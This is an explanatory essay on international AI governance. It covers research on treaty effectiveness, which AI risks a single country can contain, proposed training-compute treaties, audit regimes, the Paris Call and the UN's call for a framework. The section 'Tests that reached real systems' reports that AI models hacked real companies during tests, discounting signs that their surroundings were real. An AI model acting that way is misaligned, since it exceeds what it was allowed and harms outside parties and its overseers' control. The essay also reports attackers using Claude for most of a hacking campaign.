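In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues published a review in PNAS of research on the effects of treaties. They searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects with statistics, according to Hoffman's article for the campaign group Democracy Without Borders. They combined the results of the 82 better studies. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently did what their members intended. Those in other fields, including the environment and human rights, mostly did not.

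Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that trade is easier partly because it takes place between pairs of countries that can retaliate against each other directly, like the United States and Canada, which share the Great Lakes.

The review found that enforcement mechanisms were the only feature negotiators could choose that might make treaties outside trade and finance more effective. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, recommend using them more widely. Trager and colleagues cite the review as evidence that agreements with a trade component are more likely to succeed. That goes further than the review's main result, which was about trade and finance treaties. It does not show that an AI treaty would work as well as those treaties if its members added trade sanctions.

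All such studies must account for the fact that states choose which treaties to join. Suppose countries that join a pollution treaty cut their emissions by 20%, while others make no cuts. If the members' old factories were closing anyway, the treaty may have achieved nothing. One explanation Barrett mentions for why governments usually comply with treaties is that they may agree only to what they would have done without one.

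The bias can also make a useful treaty look harmful. If governments join because a problem is getting worse, the problem may grow faster in member countries than elsewhere even though the treaty is slowing it down. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child probably caused a rise in child labour. This is hard to establish because every UN member except the United States has ratified the convention, so there are almost no non-members for comparison. Researchers can compare countries that joined at different times, but those countries may differ in other ways.

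Choice also complicates the finding on enforcement, because governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already expect to obey. The penalties would then get credit for compliance that would have happened anyway. The ozone treaty, with its strong trade measures and large benefits for the United States, could be an example. Barrett advises negotiators to work out what they can enforce before deciding how much to demand, which seems right even if the statistics are weak. He criticises the negotiators of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change for setting emissions limits first and giving little thought to how they would keep countries in the treaty.

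## Which AI risks a country can contain alone

Negotiators need to consider AI risks separately to work out what they can enforce, because the risks have little in common. A government could deal with hiring software that rejects qualified women much as it deals with unsafe cars, because the software harms job applicants in one country. A system that escaped human control might harm everyone, and a government might have no defence against it if it escaped abroad.

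### Where cooperation pays

*What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) examines nine areas of AI policy using four factors that give states a reason to cooperate. Three of them, externalities, regulatory arbitrage and uneven governance capacity, are familiar from other technologies. The fourth is interoperability, meaning how well different countries' rules and technical systems work together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which lists the same four problems and shares an author with the earlier study, warns that incompatible standards can split markets and make safety measures less effective. If ten countries each required their own €2 million safety test, a developer would pay €20 million, and the governments still might not be able to compare the results.

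Dennis and colleagues found strong benefits from international action in five areas and lower or mixed benefits in four. The table adds a likely reason for each finding, inferred from the four factors.

| Policy area | Benefit of international action | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight of companies that rent out computing power | Strong | Customers can rent in a laxer country |
| Content provenance (showing where an image or text came from) | Strong | A label is useful only if software elsewhere can read it |
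| Model evaluations | Strong | Countries can share expensive tests and scarce experts |
| Incident monitoring | Strong | A failure in one country can warn the others |
| Risk management protocols | Strong | Developers offer the same model in many countries |
| Data privacy | Lower or mixed | Countries can protect much of their residents' data by their own laws |
| Data provenance (recording where training data came from) | Lower or mixed | Copyright and data laws differ between countries |
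| Chip distribution | Lower or mixed | A few countries control supply and have rival interests |
| Bias mitigation | Lower or mixed | Most of the harm stays at home, and ideas of fairness differ |

Regulatory arbitrage, or moving to a country with less oversight, is clearest in the case of computing power. A cloud company can usually tell roughly how much computing a customer uses and whether the customer is training a model or running a finished one. It could keep records for regulators and cut off customers who break the rules. *AI Governance Day*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), argues that international cooperation makes these companies and their customers less likely to make such a move.

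Incident monitoring depends more on countries describing incidents in the same terms. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends shared risk categories for AI, modelled on the international scale for nuclear accidents. That scale puts Chernobyl and Fukushima at level 7, its highest, so a government that hears of a level 2 event abroad knows it is far less serious. AI has no equally established scale, and one country could not create one alone.

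The low ranking of chip distribution is surprising, given how much of the debate about controlling AI concerns chips. The four factors measure how much states would gain from cooperating, but not how much a country gives up by holding back or whether its rivals could see it cheating. An area where cooperation has strong benefits can therefore be a poor prospect for a treaty, and one with mixed benefits can still be essential for one particular danger. The Centre for Future Generations' *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, a summary by one of the study's partners, would leave the four weaker areas to national governments or lighter cooperation. That seems right for bias, but not for chips if the aim is to stop anyone building superintelligence.

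The nine areas are also mostly tools, and one tool can serve several purposes. An evaluation, for example, can test whether a model discriminates or whether it can help someone make a pathogen. Sorting by risk instead makes it easier to see what a country can contain alone.

| Risk | Who may be harmed | Who can cause it | What restraint costs a country | Can the authorities see it? | Whom national law can reach | Can one country contain it? |
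|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring software | Job applicants | Employers and suppliers | Little | Yes, with good records | Nearly everyone involved | Yes |
| Sexual deepfakes | People whose photos are available | Anyone with a phone | Little | Usually only once images spread | Local offenders and large platforms | Largely |
| AI-aided hacking | Anyone who relies on computers | Criminals and states | A lot for spy agencies | Attacks more often than attackers | Local hackers and organisations with weak security | Partly |
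| AI help with biological weapons | Potentially everyone | Few people now, perhaps many later | Little, except limits on open models | Rarely before an attack | Local developers and DNA suppliers | No |
| Loss of control of an advanced system | Potentially everyone | A few developers for now | Possibly a great deal | Large training runs, but not all uses | Local developers | No |

### Hiring software and sexual deepfakes

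Software that sorts job applications often learns from an employer's past decisions, so it can copy old prejudices. Amazon abandoned an experimental tool after discovering that it marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's sports club". An employer usually has premises and a bank account in the country where it recruits, so a regulator there can find and fine it. If a foreign supplier refuses an audit, the government can forbid local employers to use its software.

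A regulator can often detect the bias from hiring records. Under a rule of thumb that American regulators adopted in 1978, a group's selection rate may indicate discrimination if it is below four-fifths of the most successful group's. If a program recommends 30 of 100 men and 18 of 100 women, the women's rate is 60% of the men's, well below that 80% threshold. With only ten men and ten women, such a gap could easily be chance, so to check small employers a regulator would need the program's supplier to provide results combined across employers.

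National law can still fail to contain these risks if it is poorly designed or weakly enforced. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that rely heavily on hiring software to publish a yearly bias audit. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so a missing audit doesn't prove a violation. The city needs a clearer rule, which it can write without asking any other government. An international standard might be harder to apply, because countries protect different groups and experts disagree about which measure of fairness to use.

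Sexual deepfakes, fake images that show a real person naked or in a sexual act, are easier to make and spread across borders. But much of the abuse is local, such as pupils making fake nudes of their classmates. Police can find these offenders, and large platforms can remove the images. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish such images without consent and requires platforms to delete them within 48 hours of a valid request.

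Some countries have also influenced foreign companies. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, after people used it to make sexual images of real women. Within days, Musk's social network X said it would stop users from generating pictures of real people in underwear in places where this was illegal. Britain, the EU and California were putting pressure on X at the same time, so the two blocks may not have been decisive.

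Anonymous foreign websites and people who run an open model at home are harder to reach. A country can therefore protect a schoolgirl from deepfakes made by her classmates much better than it can protect a famous actress from deepfakes made by strangers overseas. International labels for AI-made images would help fairly little in either case, because someone who wants to humiliate a person will avoid software that adds a label, and a label does not undo the humiliation.

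### Hacking and biological weapons

A hacker can attack a hospital from the other side of the world, and AI can now do much of the work. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was working for the Chinese state had used its model Claude against about 30 organisations. It said Claude had carried out 80% to 90% of the campaign, which succeeded in a few cases. China denied involvement. Anthropic closed the accounts, but no police force could arrest the attackers without China's help.

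*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* points to the Budapest Convention as a model for joint investigations of AI misuse. Such investigations would do little to stop hackers who work for a government, and governments with strong spy agencies do not want to give up hacking.

A country can reduce the harm from cyberattacks by improving its own security, even if it cannot reach the attackers. Suppose its organisations face 1,000 serious attacks a year, of which 1% succeed. If AI triples the number of attacks, successful ones rise from 10 to 30, and defenders would have to cut the success rate to a third of 1% to get back to 10. AI can help them do this, because a model that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the software's maker.

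Whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI is disputed. Defenders can test their software before releasing it, while attackers have to wait for the release. But an attacker needs only one flaw, and a small hospital may take months to install a repair that a large bank installs overnight. A government that pays for security at hospitals and water companies can probably contain much of the damage, even if attacks from abroad continue.

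Biological weapons leave a country with fewer defences. It can require its own AI developers to block dangerous requests and its DNA suppliers to screen orders, but an attacker abroad could use a foreign model and a foreign supplier. Vaccines and hospitals might not keep deaths to a level anyone would accept.

People disagree about how close this danger is, and the trial by Hong and colleagues, which used models from mid-2025, cannot settle the question. Developers also disagree about open models, whose users can remove the safeguards. Some see little danger in publishing current models, while others would withhold any model that might seriously help an attacker.

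A country that hosts the leading AI developers can still gain time through its own laws. If foreign developers are nine months behind and publish whatever they build, a law that stops domestic models from giving dangerous help delays the general availability of that help by about nine months. Governments could use that time to extend DNA screening or stockpile protective equipment. The same law would delay almost nothing in a country without leading developers.

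### Tests that reached real systems

Operators lose control of an AI system when it acts against their wishes and they cannot correct or stop it. Researchers disagree about how likely a catastrophic loss of control is, but a series of accidents in 2026 showed that a test meant to stay inside a laboratory can affect people outside it.

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during hacking tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic describes the cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

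The models had some evidence that their surroundings were real, but Anthropic concluded that they discounted it and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic judged this behaviour misaligned, meaning it departed from what the company intended, but found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. British government testers reported a separate incident. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

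In these accidents, people had told the models to hack something and the models hacked the wrong targets, which falls well short of a permanent loss of control. But a harmful package in a public repository can reach programmers in any country, wherever the test takes place. Even rare mistakes add up as testing expands. If ten developers each run 1,000 hacking tests a year and one test in 2,000 has an accidental internet connection, about five tests a year will be able to reach real systems.

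The country where the tests take place can do the most to prevent this. It can require developers to keep test computers physically separate from the internet and send inspectors to check. Other countries depend on it to do so, because they can claim jurisdiction under the effects doctrine only after a test has harmed their people. Computer crime laws may not help much either, because offences such as illegal access in the Budapest Convention require intent, and the developers had not meant to enter anyone's systems.

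The European Union may soon test how far its law reaches. By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026). On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin that month.

Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. The Act generally does not apply to testing before a model goes on the market, unless the test takes place in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that a model that broke into a real company was in real-world conditions. The developers could reply that this part of the Act concerns deliberate trials outside a laboratory, and that they had planned a simulation. If the developers are right, the EU could restrict the sale of a finished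 model but could do little under the Act about the earlier tests, which may be the most dangerous stage for loss of control.

### A treaty that bans large training runs

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. The book's website offers *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which would ban the development of superintelligence and the steps towards it. According to its introduction, the treaty's writers are not experts in international law and the numbers are guesses.

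The treaty would prohibit any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, roughly three times what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. Further training of an existing model could use at most 10²³ operations. Developers planning a run of 10²² to 10²⁴ operations would have to submit their code to a new International Superintelligence Agency and wait for approval. Smaller runs would need no permission.

Members would have to place every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in a declared site that the agency monitors. That many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover many universities as well as large companies. Members would have 120 days to find and move the chips. If the agency could not verify how a site was using its chips, the operator would have to switch them off.

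An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second at the precision the treaty uses as its standard. At full speed, 16 of them would take two years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations, and real training runs are usually much slower. But 100 such groups working together could reach it in about a week, which helps explain why the draft would also restrict research into ways of spreading training over many sites.

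The draft also restricts research that makes AI training more efficient, because better methods would let developers build more capable models within the same limit. The agency would interview researchers and might monitor where they work and live. These restrictions would keep the limit effective for longer, but they would also extend the treaty from data centers to the research of individual scientists, where violations are much harder to detect.

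The agency's 15-member council would include the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, but none would have a veto over inspections. A majority could order an inspection of a suspicious site, and the country concerned would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. No member would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year unless the council changed the limit.

If sanctions and other measures failed, the treaty would allow a member to sabotage, seize or bomb AI facilities in another country, whether or not that country had joined. Any attack would have to be necessary and proportionate, and members would agree not to treat it as aggression. A member could withdraw with a year's notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. It would remain open to attack if it later tried to build superintelligence.

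Bombing data centres in countries that never joined the treaty raises a serious legal problem, because a treaty cannot take away a non-member's rights. The UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and many lawyers reject force against a threat that is still developing. The country attacked would probably regard the bombing as an act of war. If it had nuclear weapons, enforcing the treaty could itself cause a catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that superintelligence would be worse, but that would persuade only governments that share their estimate of the danger.

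### A treaty that lets development continue

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a more limited system, in which developers could train a model above a threshold if they passed audits of the model, their security and their management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could halt development if the risks were unacceptable.

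Scholefield and colleagues also compare the thresholds in other proposals. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil suggested 10²¹ operations in 2023, while the campaign group PauseAI suggested 10²⁵. A draft treaty by Tolga Bilge would let only a joint international laboratory work above 10²³. Trager and colleagues suggested 10²⁴ for their system of certifying countries. These thresholds trigger different duties, so the table compares only their size.

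| Proposal or law | Operations in training | Time on 16 H100 chips at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ | About 18 hours |
| Bilge | 10²³ | About 73 days |
| Trager and colleagues, and the draft ban on superintelligence | 10²⁴ | About 2 years |
| PauseAI, and the EU's AI Act | 10²⁵ | About 20 years |
| American executive order of 2023, since revoked | 10²⁶ | About 200 years |

The highest threshold is 100,000 times the lowest. The gap partly reflects disagreement about danger, since the strictest campaigners want to stop models that most governments consider safe. It also reflects a practical tradeoff, because a low threshold catches more risky work but requires inspectors to watch far more people.

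A conditional treaty would be easier for governments to accept because it would not require them to give up advanced AI. But the treaty relies on audits that can distinguish safe models from dangerous ones. Scholefield and colleagues describe evaluation as an immature science, in which small changes to a question can greatly alter the result. Britain's AI Security Institute has said its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

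Suppose developers submit 105 models, of which five are dangerous. A test flags four of the five, but also ten of the 100 harmless ones. If regulators must prove that a model is dangerous before stopping it, they will struggle, because ten of the 14 flagged models are harmless. If developers must instead prove that their models are safe, the ten harmless models face delays. Miotti and Wasil favour putting the burden of proof on developers. That seems reasonable for the most capable systems, where a missed danger could do far more harm than a delay, but the dangerous model that passes the test would still get through.

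### The case for networks

Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) doubt that any central body could keep up with AI. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, they instead favour strengthening a network of governments, standards bodies and other organisations that work on parts of the problem. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) likewise states that no existing body has the capacity or authority to coordinate everything, and predicts that AI governance will resemble that of finance or food safety, where no single organisation is in charge.

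A network can act quickly because its members don't all have to agree. Safety institutes in a few countries can develop a test this year, and others can adopt it later. This approach suits most of the areas where Dennis and colleagues found strong benefits, such as evaluations and incident monitoring. But members can ignore a rule they dislike, so a network has little power over a government that wants to develop AI faster than its rivals.

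The draft ban also partly answers the objection about speed. The agency's director could change the training limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous, and the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Creating the agency would be slow, because governments would have to negotiate and ratify a treaty that gave an international official unusual power over their most valuable industry.

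Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) argue in *Global AI Governance* that competition between states, in which AI is central, is a deeper obstacle. Existing international institutions also work badly, and governments disagree about what matters most. They conclude that strengthening existing institutions and improving coordination between them is more realistic. On this view, rivalry between the United States and China leaves little room for a treaty on superintelligence.

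Rivals can agree to treaties, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they limited nuclear tests and missiles during the Cold War. But those treaties left each side with a large arsenal and covered things the other could observe from a distance. A ban on superintelligence would require both countries to give up a possible lead and accept inspectors in their data centres. Roberts and colleagues are probably right about what governments will accept now, but a serious accident or better ways to verify compliance could change that.

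Governments can start with a network of safety institutes and decide on a treaty later. The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose would give legal powers to such a network, and the institutes would first need to agree on their tests. Work on common tests is useful even if no treaty follows, but governments risk treating it as a substitute for a treaty and doing nothing about developers that fail the tests or refuse to take them.

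### The Paris Call

On 21 September 2026, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human control over the most advanced AI. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported that France had not signed. Seven weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting at the Élysée Palace that produced a separate declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

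The list of signatories has changed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. It also names ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral, and notes that the declaration is still open to others. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits Japan's Sakana AI, one of the ten companies.

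The United States, China, Google and Meta are on neither list. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions but did not sign (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The declaration therefore does not bind the two leading AI powers, even politically, and it leaves out two of the companies whose models had broken into outside systems that year.

The signatories promise to develop a common framework for evaluating advanced models, publish non-sensitive results and share information about serious incidents. These promises cover three of the five areas where Dennis and colleagues saw strong benefits. Developers also commit to being able to shut down their models, including during training and internal use, which is when the accidents of 2026 happened. Governments recognise the need to settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage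 that crosses borders.

The declaration's wording leaves plenty of room for inaction. Developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories will explore whether a new mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help. They set no common limit on how much risk a developer may take, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth. The published versions also differ on verification, a sensitive point. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes it among the matters that need immediate results, while the Canadian version leaves it out.

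The Paris Call looks more like the start of a network than a step towards a ban. It cannot make any developer stop, but it could still be useful if the companies report accidents promptly and governments compare their tests, because neither requires the United States or China to sign.

### A framework within a year

On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. He suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)). He also wanted countries to share information about near misses so that they could learn of dangers others had already found (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage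 AI risks worldwide* (2026)).

Many countries at the summit were more concerned with gaining the means to use and regulate AI at all. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said every country should be able to build and test AI on its own terms. Participants proposed regional pools of AI chips that poorer countries could share, which would help their regulators test models. A modest pool would be far too small to train a leading model, so it need not add much to the danger of losing control of AI.

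The next day Guterres took his appeal to the UN Security Council. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he called for common baselines for the most advanced systems and common ways to verify their risks, and said companies must be accountable for what they build. He pointed to two new UN bodies that could help, a scientific panel on AI and a forum where every country has a voice. These bodies can inform governments but cannot inspect laboratories or halt training runs.

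One year is very little time to negotiate a binding agreement, though it may be enough to settle on a set of principles. The United States seems to prefer a lighter approach. In September President Trump brought together technology executives who signed an agreement based mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). The industry is also divided. Some executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX are urging a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead.

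The Security Council could in principle impose duties on every country without a treaty, as it did in 2004 to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. For example, it could require each government to license its largest AI developers or to keep hacking tests off the internet. But the United States and China can each veto such a resolution, so the Council cannot force either country to accept limits on its own developers.
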